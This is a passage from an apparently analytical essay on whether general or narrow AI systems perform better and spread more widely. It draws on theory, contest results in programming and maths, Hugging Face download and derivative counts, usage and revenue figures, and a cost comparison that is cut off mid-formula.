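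Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this reply precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. Nearly all possible datasets are as hard to compress as the coin tosses. At most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which no one could learn anything. The datasets people care about compress well, and neural networks also favour simple patterns.

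In one of their experiments, they took tables of data on subjects such as advert clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained an image-recognition network on the images. The network is designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which makes no sense for columns in a table, but it still predicted well. In another experiment, they combined a network that does well on small sets of photographs with one that does well on large sets, and added a preference for the simpler of the two. The combination did well on both small and large sets.

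These results concern learning methods, though, not finished systems. A network for airline delays and one for photographs can share a design and still both be narrow. Goldblum and colleagues give good reason to expect laboratories to reuse one general design for many purposes, as they have done with the transformer, which underlies most language models. It doesn't follow that they should train one model for all those purposes. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that with more computing power, developers need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from training only on proteins.

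They also cite proofs that planning can become intractable in the worst case, and suggest that a specialist can avoid this by restricting the situations it has to handle. But a general system doesn't have to solve the worst cases either. It could plan deliveries, holidays and building work without solving every planning problem a mathematician could construct.

### When tasks help or harm one another

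The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether training on a second task makes a model better or worse at the first. Either can happen. Researchers call it negative transfer when the second task makes the model worse at the first.

Training adjusts each of a model's parameters to reduce the error on the current examples. When two tasks push the same parameter in opposite directions, it can settle on a value that suits neither. Tasks that push it in the same direction in effect supply extra data for each other.

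A small invented case shows what decides between the two. A company wants to predict how long deliveries take in Leeds and in York. The true averages differ by 0.3 hours, and individual deliveries vary with a standard deviation of 1 hour. It can estimate each city separately, or pool the data and use one figure for both. If d is the true difference, σ the standard deviation and n the number of deliveries it has seen in each city, the expected squared errors are:

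separate: σ²/n

pooled: d²/4 + σ²/(2n)

Pooling halves the error from noise but adds an error from ignoring the difference between the cities. With ten deliveries per city, pooling is more accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.0725 against 0.1 for separate estimates. With a thousand per city, its error is about 23 times larger, at 0.023 against 0.001. Pooling is more accurate only if d² < 2σ²/n. Learning tasks together helps when they are similar or when data are scarce, and the specialist does better by comparison as data on its own task accumulate.

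The company could also start from the pooled figure and correct it for each city as data come in. Fine-tuning a base model is a more elaborate version of this. A large enough network can also store both the common pattern and the exceptions, so the tasks need not conflict. Researchers at Facebook saw this when they trained a single language model on up to 100 languages. Adding languages at first helped those with little text. Beyond some point, adding more to a model of the same size made its performance worse, but a larger model recovered some of the loss.

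Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning one task can improve performance on related ones. Their prediction that breadth lowers performance is therefore most likely to hold for small models, unrelated tasks, and tasks with plenty of data.

### Experts inside one model

Many of the largest language models now use a mixture of experts. Each model contains many blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small router that picks a few experts to process each piece of text. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as a concession to specialisation, because the model achieves its breadth by dividing the work among its experts.

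A mixture-of-experts model may work like a group of specialists, but that doesn't help to decide which kind of system spreads. Developers train the experts together with the router that chooses between them, and release them all as one file. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) shows formally that a finished mixture of experts is still a single fixed function from text to predictions. The router responds to the text and isn't given a label for the task. The experts also don't have to match specialities that a customer would recognise. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious link between topics and experts.

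Selection can favour general systems even if they contain specialists, because a buyer usually can't take the chemistry expert without the rest. If the model is popular, people copy all its experts together, including any that contribute nothing to its popularity. Similarly, an animal's organs differ from one another but are reproduced only when the whole animal reproduces.

### Which distinctions survive training

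Dalla Riva also offers the most exact account of what a broad mix of tasks does to a model. He treats a language model as something that sorts situations in the world into groups and then predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the group and the text so far. Lumping British and American spelling together, for example, costs nothing until the text reaches "colour". If the model makes the best possible use of its groups, its average error is

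L = H(Y | C, W) + E[JS]

The first term is the unpredictability of the next token Y given the text so far, C, and the true situation, W, which no model can remove. The second is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence within the groups, which measures how much the right predictions differ between situations that the model has grouped together. It is zero only if the model never groups situations that its training text would distinguish. So training rewards a model for keeping the distinctions that its mix of tasks uses, but not for keeping others.

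He then adds a pressure for simplicity, with strength β. Splitting a group in two is worthwhile only if

gain in prediction > β · h(λ)

where λ is the share of the group that falls on one side of the split and h(λ) is the entropy of the split, which is 1 bit if the halves are equally common. The distinctions that go first are those that gain little for their cost.

This gives a better argument for specialists than the No Free Lunch theorem does. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.01 and a distinction between two equally common accounting rules improves predictions by 0.5 bits wherever it matters. In a collection of company accounts, it might matter in one context out of ten, for an average gain of 0.05 bits, so the model keeps it. In a broad collection of text, it might matter in one context out of a thousand, for an average gain of 0.0005 bits, so the model drops it. The accounting rules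 are too rare in the broad collection to be worth storing, even though nothing else there conflicts with them.

But another of Dalla Riva's theorems favours generalists. If a general model has no avoidable error on the whole mix of tasks, it has none on any task in the mix, so no specialist can beat it at the specialist's own task. A specialist will do worse than the general model on other tasks if it has dropped distinctions those tasks need. The theorem depends on the general model being large enough, and well enough trained, to keep every distinction that any of the tasks uses. A model under strong pressure for simplicity doesn't meet that condition, so the two theorems are consistent.

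His experiments used tiny models. He doesn't give a parameter count, but he based them on microgpt, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that fits a language model into about 200 lines of code. The models were trained on texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*. Those trained on English, French and German made larger errors on Italian and Finnish, and even larger errors on the Voynich manuscript, written in an undeciphered script.

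In another experiment, Dalla Riva trained models on code in Lisp, a computer language full of nested brackets, and varied how much of the code kept its brackets. He then tested whether the models predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with the brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets scored −0.002, meaning they did not distinguish between the two. The score was 0.46 with brackets in a tenth of the training code and 0.78 with brackets in all of it. He then let a population of training recipes reproduce according to their scores, and over 25 generations the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

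Here the program copied recipes and selected among them using a test that Dalla Riva had chosen. The test rewarded one narrow skill, and the population moved towards it. A broader test would presumably have favoured a broader diet. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that the market for commercial models meets his theory's assumptions, which he thinks are more plausible in small controlled populations like his own.

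### Early contests between specialists and general models

In theory, therefore, either a general or a narrow system could perform better, depending on model size, the amount of data for each task and how closely the tasks are related. Direct comparisons are more informative, though few of them hold everything else equal.

In March 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained from scratch on about half financial documents and half general text. Within months, other researchers tried GPT-4, which had no particular focus on finance, on some of the same tests. GPT-4 got roughly three quarters right on a test that involves several rounds of questions and calculations from company reports, while BloombergGPT got 43 per cent. BloombergGPT still did well at identifying the names of companies and people. GPT-4 was very probably a much larger model, so the two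 differed in budget as well as in how specialised their training was.

On a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, the lead alternated between models tuned for medicine and a general model, and each time it went to the system based on the newer or better general model. Med-PaLM 2, a version of Google's PaLM 2 tuned for medical questions, scored 86.5 per cent in 2023. Later that year, researchers at Microsoft got 90.2 per cent from GPT-4 with more elaborate prompting, without tuning it for medicine. In 2024 Google tuned its newer Gemini model for medicine and reached 91.1 per cent.

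In the mathematical olympiad for school students, by contrast, more general systems have scored higher than specialised ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and they took up to three days on some problems. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35, working in ordinary English within the time limit for human contestants. Gemini's entry was still somewhat specialised, because Google had given it some extra worked solutions and general advice on olympiad problems.

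### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a more detailed comparison in programming. OpenAI started with o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering. It then adapted o1 into o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest in which school students solve six programming problems for up to 100 points each.

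OpenAI specialised o1 by training it further on hard programming problems and by having engineers build a procedure around it by hand. The procedure split each problem into its scored subtasks, generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

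o1 had a rating of 1673 on Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers. The extra training raised this to 1807, and the full procedure to 2214, above 98 per cent of competitors. In the olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Choosing 50 of its programs at random would have given 156 points.

OpenAI then tested o3, the next general model, without hand-built splitting or grouping. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. On the same olympiad problems, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. An early version of the model had a Codeforces rating of 2724. To check the output of a fast program, o3 often wrote a slower but reliable one, which replaced some of what the engineers had built into o1-ioi by hand.

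This isn't a controlled test of breadth, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1. It also ran o3 on the olympiad problems after the event, although it checked that they weren't in the training data. The fairest comparison for specialisation is between o1-ioi and o1, the general model it was built from. O1-ioi was rated 541 points higher than o1, but o3, the next general model, was rated 510 points higher than o1-ioi. OpenAI published the o3 result about five months after the contest.

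In the following year's contest, the specialisation could be entirely outside the model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for generating programs with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, and then grouping and ranking them. The model reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with this procedure. People who copy such a system copy a general model and a narrow program together, and they can discard the program without changing the model.

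The most useful recent evidence comes from Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They tuned two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models for programming contests. The small one has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and the large one has 550 billion, with 55 billion active. (Both are mixtures of experts, so a narrow system can have internal experts too.) They ran every model themselves on the 2025 olympiad, a 2025 contest for university teams called the ICPC, and a benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro. These are the scores for a single attempt, as a percentage of points for the olympiad and of problems solved for the other two:

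| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Nemotron, general | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Small Nemotron, tuned for contests | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Large Nemotron, general | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Large Nemotron, tuned for contests | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

Tuning raised the small model from poor performance to roughly the level of a general model with eighteen times as many parameters. It beat the larger model on the olympiad and lost narrowly on the other two tests. This is a strong result for specialisation, particularly for anyone who pays to run the model.

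Tuning raised the large model's olympiad score by only 5.2 points, compared with 26.8 for the small one. But their training differed, because the small model was trained with three passes over a larger set of examples and also had a round of reinforcement learning. The large model still finished ahead, and Ficek and colleagues attribute its smaller gain to its much stronger starting point, which left less for specialisation to add.

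GLM-5.2, another developer's general model, beat both of the researchers' specialists on all three tests, even though the researchers hadn't tuned it for contests. So a specialist can beat the general model it came from and still lose to a different general model.

Most of the small specialist's improvement also came from a general model. It started with the parameters of one general model and was distilled from another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by training on 1.2 million worked solutions which that model had generated. It then scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on LiveCodeBench Pro. Without those solutions, reinforcement learning raised the original small model's olympiad score only from 21.7 to 24.9 per cent.

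Ficek and colleagues gave each tuned model five rounds of attempts at the 2025 olympiad, with feedback on its scores between rounds. The small model reached 468 points and the large one 502, both above the gold threshold of 438.3. The small model was ahead after the first round, but the large one gained more from the feedback.

They then adapted the large model further for the 2026 olympiad, using the 2025 problems to choose their methods, and ran it during the contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. The organisers didn't supervise the run or include it in the rankings. The result shows how well a specialised system can perform, but no general system took part under the same conditions, so nobody can say how much of the score was due to specialisation.

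### Chess, weather and proteins

Outside language, narrow systems seem much less likely to be overtaken by general ones. Even on an ordinary computer, the free chess program Stockfish plays far better than any human. When general language models played one another in a public chess tournament in August 2025, the world number one Magnus Carlsen guessed that the winner, o3, played at a rating of about 1200, the level of a casual player. Top chess programs have ratings above 3500, though on a separate scale.

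A general-purpose design can perform well at a single task. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained a transformer on ten million chess games in which the chess engine Stockfish had evaluated the positions. The model had 270 million parameters, far fewer than a modern large language model, and did not search ahead, yet it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. The same design works for language, but DeepMind trained this model only on chess. One would expect this result from Goldblum and colleagues' findings, and it is also consistent with what Goldfeder and colleagues say about proteins.

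Google DeepMind trained its weather forecasting model, GenCast, on about forty years of records. In 2024 it beat the leading European forecasting system on 97 per cent of the measures its makers compared. Microsoft took a broader approach with Aurora, training it on many kinds of atmospheric data, then fine-tuning it separately for air pollution, ocean waves, storm tracks and detailed forecasts. These tasks belong to one family, so Aurora is still a narrow system, but within that family it follows the pattern of a base model and its derivatives.

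Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind. It predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of chemical units, and its second version won a 2020 prediction contest by a wide margin. However, the systems it beat were also built to predict protein structure. The result shows what a team can achieve by concentrating on one problem, but it doesn't show that a broader model would have done worse.

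AlphaFold's later history suggests that the argument for concentration can be taken too far. The third version, in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. It was more accurate than many earlier tools that covered only one of these tasks. On antibodies, it was also more accurate than a version of AlphaFold specialised in proteins that bind to each other. The tasks share the same physics, and data on some of them are scarce, so breadth should help here, going by the pooling example.

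### What separates the cases

Chess, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction each have a clear objective, such as winning the game or matching the measured temperature. Each also has plenty of relevant data, or in chess a simulator that can produce as many games as needed. Little of this data is ordinary text, so training a model on the whole internet prepares it less for these tasks than one might expect. In terms of the delivery example, separate estimates do better here because n is large and the tasks differ greatly from others.

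By contrast, nearly all the successful specialist systems for answering questions about medicine and finance began as general models. They need language and knowledge from well outside their field, because a patient may describe a symptom in an unexpected way, and an investor's question may depend on a lawsuit, a war or a change in the law. They also have relatively few good examples from within the field to learn from.

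Breadth matters less when the language task is small and repetitive. In 2024 the company Predibase fine-tuned ten fairly small general models on 31 tasks each. On average, the tuned versions beat GPT-4 by 10 points. They did best on narrow jobs such as sorting sentences into categories, while GPT-4 stayed ahead on a few broader ones, including writing Python code and a wide-ranging exam. GPT-4 is long out of date, but Ficek and colleagues' small model shows that focused tuning can still make up for a large gap in size.

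Programming contests have features that help both specialists and general models. A computer can run and score any program, so the objective is clear and a specialist is easy to train. But the developer of a general model can use the same scores, and the model also learns about programming from the rest of its training data. A specialist can keep an advantage from data or a simulator only if developers of general models can't use them or don't bother to. That may be the case with weather records, but these developers have good reason to use code.

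The answer also depends on whether a specialist is compared with the general model it was tuned from or with that model's successor. Someone choosing a derivative model for one job this month will often do best with a tuned one. A laboratory choosing a recipe for its next base model may learn more from the jump from o1 to o3, where a better general model overtook a specialist within months. Selection for performance can therefore favour narrow systems among derivatives and general ones among base models.

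None of these comparisons shows that breadth caused a general model's success, because GPT-4 and o3 also had more resources than BloombergGPT and o1-ioi. To isolate the effect of breadth, someone would have to train two models of the same size with the same computing power, one on contest programming alone and the other on everything, and then compare their programs. If the broad model wrote better programs, even developers who wanted only good code would have a reason to select for breadth, whereas if the narrow model did, breadth would be a by-product of selection for something else.

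General and narrow systems don't always have to compete. A language model that can run other programs can use Stockfish to choose a chess move or AlphaFold to predict a structure, without being good at either task itself. Each use starts another instance of the narrow program, so the spread of general systems would increase the number of running copies of the best narrow programs.

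## Which AI systems are actually copied, used and paid for?

Tests show which AI systems perform best, but people also choose systems by price, habit and convenience. People still make nearly all of these choices, so we can study selection by looking at what they pick. Investors, developers and ordinary users pick different things, so whether selection favours general or narrow AI depends a lot on whose choices we count.

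### The case that general systems are already winning

Revenue and investment suggest that selection favours general AI. In October 2025 OpenAI said that 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, its general assistant. News organisations put the company's revenue for that year at about $13 billion, nearly all from general models. Both figures are unaudited. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to their published accounts, and all four gave AI as a main reason for spending more.

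The gap in training computation is even wider. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a general model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is more than 100,000 times its estimate for the protein-structure system AlphaFold 2, about 3 × 10^21. Managers and investors keep choosing to reuse the training methods for general models at a larger scale.

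Developers who pay by the request also choose general models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 300 language models. Traffic has grown very much since then. The Japanese news site @IT (2026), summarising a report by Mozilla, lists the busiest models on OpenRouter in June 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first with 18.4 trillion tokens, followed by four other models with openly available parameters and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All six are general language models, and together they handled about 82 trillion tokens that month.

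However, OpenRouter offers hardly anything except language models, so its figures can't show how their use compares with that of narrow systems such as fraud detectors. Aubakirova and colleagues describe the platform as representative of how people use language models, but Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using its data in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, because its users and models are a limited selection and its figures are skewed towards models that developers can't easily reach elsewhere.

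The $400 billion isn't all for general AI either. The same companies use their data centres to store customers' files, choose adverts and rank videos, and Amazon's total includes warehouses.

### Narrow systems in the background

Most people probably use narrow AI, without noticing, more often than they use a chatbot. When someone opens Facebook, recommendation models score posts and adverts by how likely that person is to respond to them. Facebook's engineers wrote in 2019 that the company's AI systems made more than 200 trillion predictions a day. By comparison, ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Visa said in 2019 that its fraud detection had checked all 127 billion payments on its network the year before, each in about a millisecond.

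Comparing predictions with messages understates ChatGPT's relative use, because filling one page can take thousands of predictions, each needing very little computing power. Computing time is a better measure. In 2020 Facebook's engineers reported that recommendation models used about 79 per cent of the computing time that the company's data centres spent running AI models. ChatGPT came out two years later, so this figure is weak evidence of the balance today.

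Narrow systems also earn a great deal, although customers don't buy them directly. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, roughly fifteen times OpenAI's, and nearly all of it came from advertising. OpenAI has grown much faster since, so the gap is closing. It is also hard to say how much of Meta's revenue is due to its recommendation models, because Meta would sell some adverts even if it placed them at random, just as newspapers sold adverts before computers.

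Selection among these systems follows an unusually clear criterion. Engineers give a new version of a recommender to a small share of users and keep it if those users click or buy more than the rest. An ability that doesn't increase clicks or purchases, such as writing poems, gives a version no advantage. Some of these systems are still very large. In 2025 Meta described GEM, a model for recommending adverts that it had trained on thousands of processors. Meta transfers GEM's knowledge to many smaller models that do the ranking. GEM and these smaller models resemble a general base model and its derivatives, but they are all narrow because they have the same objective.

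### What people download

We can count downloads only for open models, whose files anyone can fetch. Most of these are on Hugging Face, a website that hosts nearly 3 million models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million of them. The most downloaded was a classifier from the developer Falconsai that detects sexually explicit images.

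By July 2026 another narrow model was ahead. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most downloaded models and found that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 255 million downloads, or 9.1 per cent of the total. This model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that search software can find other sentences with similar meanings. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) gives its downloads over seven months as 1.55 billion. No model published in 2026 was among the top 25, and thirteen of those carried the date 2022. (Some may be older still, because Hugging Face gave every model uploaded before March 2022 that date.)

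Among models on Hugging Face that state their size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads and those with over 100 billion for about 1 per cent, according to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm. But a small model isn't necessarily narrow. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that about three quarters of downloads of open language models go to those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Many of these models, such as the smaller versions of Meta's Llama, are general by the definition used here, even if they do most tasks worse than their larger versions.

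Longpre and colleagues provide better evidence because they recorded what kind of model people were downloading. Software downloads many models automatically, which is a serious flaw in the data. For example, one popular program for running language models downloads an old Meta model every time its developers test a change, though hardly anyone uses that model. To reduce this problem, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. For some results, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, assuming that people who want a model for real work will usually have found a newer one by then.

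For their breakdown by type, they had people label the models that made the weekly top 200, which accounted for about half of all downloads. These are some of the shares for 2025:

| Type of model | Share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Image generation | 23.0% |
| Text embedding and classification | 22.9% |
| Text generation | 20.3% |
| Audio | 9.2% |
| Image embedding | 6.6% |
| Generation in several media | 3.3% |

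Embedding means turning text or images into lists of numbers, as all-MiniLM does. Even if we count every model that generates text or several media as general, general models made up less than a quarter of downloads. About a tenth of downloads were of models with no documented type, too few to make general models the majority. Even OpenAI owed its popularity on Hugging Face between 2022 and 2024 largely to two narrow models: CLIP, which people use to compare images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

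The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few very large models pull up the mean, while the typical download is still very small.

Companies' own download figures are harder to trust. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that its Qwen models had over 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million in 2026 for Google and 227 million for Meta. But the Google and Meta figures come from Hugging Face, where Qwen's all-time total was 942 million by March 2026, according to @IT. Alibaba seems to be counting more than Hugging Face downloads, perhaps including those from other websites. Even if its figure is right, the more than 460 Qwen models together had only about twice as many downloads as all-MiniLM.

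Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Someone can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, or never open it. Download counts also exclude closed models, which account for 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue, according to earlier work cited by Longpre and colleagues.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues also drew family trees of open models, using the records developers can add when they upload a fine-tuned model to show which model it came from. For example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, five were fine-tuned and the rest were compressed versions. Only two of the eighteen had offspring of their own.

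The researchers used each model's metadata as a stand-in for DNA. This short record lists the model's task, languages, licence and so on. They measured how much two records overlapped by counting the terms in each and giving more weight to rare ones. Models from the same family overlapped more than models picked at random, which indicates a kind of inheritance.

More surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than either was like the parent. Random mutation would do the opposite. If each offspring kept 90 per cent of its parent's tags and changed the rest at random, it would match its parent on 90 per cent of tags but its sibling on only about 81 per cent. Developers must be making similar changes to the same parent. (Some of this is probably due to software that fills in the same tags automatically. About 30 per cent of derivatives have documentation with a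 phrase such as "automatically generated".)

The changes to language tags look like specialisation. Large base models tend to list many languages, while their descendants tend to list one or a few, usually including English. Task tags changed between parent and offspring 23 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of these changes fitted a single ordering. This ordering shows no clear trend towards either breadth or specialisation. Going from translation to text generation might broaden a model's job, since a text generator can also translate, but classification comes later in the ordering and is usually narrower. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that the ordering follows the stages by which developers build models.

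None of these tags measures what a model can do. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English customer emails may tag it "English", even though it can probably still read French. "Text generation", the most common task tag, covers both a general assistant and a model tuned to write product descriptions. Developers can also apply tags loosely. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms, yet many derivatives are tagged with a much more permissive licence. Laufer and colleagues could also use only the links that developers had recorded, and they counted two sizes of the same Qwen model as separate families.

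Laufer and colleagues interpret the drift in tags as a response to pressures from the environment, such as demand for products in English. They may be right, but the drift alone isn't evidence of selection. In the Price equation, a difference between parents and their offspring belongs in the last term, while selection appears in the covariance, which depends on whether broad parents leave more offspring than narrow ones.

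Counts of derivatives, which are models adapted or converted from an existing one, come closer to measuring which systems are copied. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Alibaba's Qwen models are mainly general language models, and developers outside the company did nearly all the copying. The AI Wire reports that the Qwen team had published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to a format for running on ordinary computers.

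Yet when Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the single model with the most offspring was FLUX.1-dev, which makes images from written descriptions. It can draw almost anything, but that is still one task. A slightly different count, Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, allows a comparison with Qwen:

| | Derivatives | Models they came from | Derivatives per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 271 | about 500 |
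| Black Forest Labs (maker of FLUX) | 38,823 | 17 | about 2,300 |

Qwen has the larger lineage, but Black Forest Labs has more than four times as many derivatives per parent model. About 97 per cent of the Black Forest Labs derivatives are adapters, small add-on files that might teach the model to draw in one artist's style. Adapters are quick to make, which helps explain why there are so many. Laufer and colleagues found that adapters and compressed models are far less likely than fully fine-tuned ones to have derivatives of their own, so having many direct descendants doesn't guarantee a model much influence on later generations.

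### The measures side by side

The table compares six ways of measuring what spreads, each of which reflects choices by different people.

| Measure | Who selects | What leads | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct models | Anyone who makes one | Probably narrow systems | Weak. Tags don't show breadth, and companies' private models are missing. |
| Downloads | Developers, partly through automatic software | Narrow systems | Fairly good for open models. There is nothing on closed ones. |
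| Derivatives | Developers choosing a parent | General language models in total, but image generators per parent | Fair. Many family links are unrecorded. |
| Queries | Users, and companies that build AI into products | Narrow systems if every prediction counts, otherwise unclear | Weak. The figures are old and in different units. |
| Revenue | Customers and advertisers | General systems in direct sales, narrow ones if advertising counts | Mixed. Meta's accounts are audited, OpenAI's figures aren't, and nobody knows how much advertising revenue is due to AI. |
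| Training compute | Laboratories and their investors | General systems, by a huge margin | Fair. These are outside estimates, and makers of recommenders publish little. |

Training compute and direct sales are the best guides to what the next large base models will be like, because laboratories and investors respond to them. Both measures favour general systems. Downloads and queries are better guides to which kinds of AI are running in the world, and narrow systems do much better on those measures.

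### Do buyers want breadth?

General models could sell well even if no buyer cared about breadth. If one customer wants computer code, another wants help with letters and a third wants recipes, the same model can serve all three, although each would be just as happy with a specialist. The seller would then have a reason to prefer a broad model, probably lower cost, even though no individual buyer does.

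People use general models mostly for a few kinds of task. Researchers at OpenAI and the economist David Deming studied messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts in 2025. Nearly 80 per cent of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, and about 4 per cent of messages were about programming. By contrast, Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming on OpenRouter grew from about 11 per cent of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November.

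The OpenRouter figures exaggerate the change. According to the study, consistent task labels begin only in May 2025, so it isn't clear where the 11 per cent comes from. The labels come from an automatic classifier run on about 0.25 per cent of prompts. Programmers also paste in a lot of code, which makes their prompts three to four times as long as general ones. If a programming request uses 3.5 times as many tokens as any other, then programming accounts for half of all tokens with only about 22 per cent of requests. That share is still far larger than on ChatGPT, so the two groups of customers seem to want different things from similar models.

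For most of the period studied, over 60 per cent of spending on programming through OpenRouter went to Anthropic's Claude models, which can also discuss history or plan a holiday. The buyers seem to want these models for their coding, though programming may itself need more breadth than is obvious. For example, someone who asks for payroll software needs a model that understands a request in ordinary English and knows something about tax.

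Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, fast model that xAI built for programming, was the closest thing on OpenRouter to a model that only codes. By late 2025 it was handling more tokens than any other reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering), even excluding the period when xAI gave it away. So buyers will switch to a more specialised model, although this one also differed from its rivals in price and speed, and it could still hold an ordinary conversation. By June 2026 it was no longer among the six most used models, all of which were general.

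Prices suggest that buyers pay extra for performance. Long Yue (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the bank UBS found about 60 per cent of companies had put some limit on their AI spending. Many now use routing, in which software sends simple tasks to cheap models and saves expensive ones for complex reasoning, important code and long documents. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 costs $5 per million tokens of output, while its most expensive model costs $50. Both models are general, so buyers pay the extra $45 for better work on hard tasks rather than for a wider range of tasks.

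Routing could still help narrow systems. A company that uses software to choose a model for each request can add a specialist model without staff learning anything new. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which also uses OpenRouter data, finds that many apps already use several models at once. But companies currently seem to route requests mainly by difficulty, and the cheap models they use are mostly general too.

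Individuals may have more reason to pay for breadth. A person with one subscription doesn't know what they will need next month, and may not want to look for the right specialist each time. The published totals can't show how common this is, because they add all the customers together. A model whose thousand customers each use it for a different task has the same totals as a model whose thousand customers each use it for all of those tasks. Specialists could take the first model's customers one group at a time, but would find it much harder to win over the second model's.

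## Is it cheaper to build one general system or many narrow ones?

A company can sell one broad model to customers who each want it for a single task, if that costs less than building a specialist for each of them. The customers can share the cost of training the general model, but each answer usually costs more from a large general model than from a small specialist. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how many tasks there are and how often people need each one done. It also depends on whether developers can use the general model to make the specialists.

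### How developers make a narrow model from a general one

Developers who fine-tune a model start from its existing parameters instead of random numbers. They collect examples of the job, such as customer emails with good replies, and run the model on them. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the good replies more likely. A few thousand examples may be enough, because the model doesn't have to learn English again.

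A technique called LoRA makes it cheaper to adapt a trained model by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small correction to them. Suppose one table of parameters has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the original.

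Fine-tuning doesn't shrink the model, so each answer costs as much to produce as before. Distillation does lower the running cost, as a comparison of the two methods in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) points out. Researchers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. If developers have access to the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from those as well as from its written answers. For example, the teacher might put a complaint down as 70 per cent likely to be about late delivery, 25 per cent damaged goods and 5 per cent billing. A person labelling the complaint would just write "late delivery", which loses the information that it also looks a bit like a complaint about damage. The student's error on this example is

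−Σ p(k) log q(k)

where p(k) is the teacher's probability for answer k and q(k) is the student's. It is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Outsiders who distil a commercial model often have only its written answers, so they train on those instead.

To make a narrow student, developers record the teacher's outputs on one kind of task. The student is usually a small general model that they fine-tune on the larger teacher's answers, as with Ficek and colleagues' small programming specialist, so most narrow language models are derived from two general ones.

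### A worked example

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a general model costs $100 million to train, $50,000 to adapt to each task and 1 cent per query. A narrow model costs $2 million per task to build from scratch and 0.1 cents per query. With N tasks and q queries per task over the lifetime of the models, the total costs in dollars are:

general: 100,000,000 + N × (50,000 + 0.01q)

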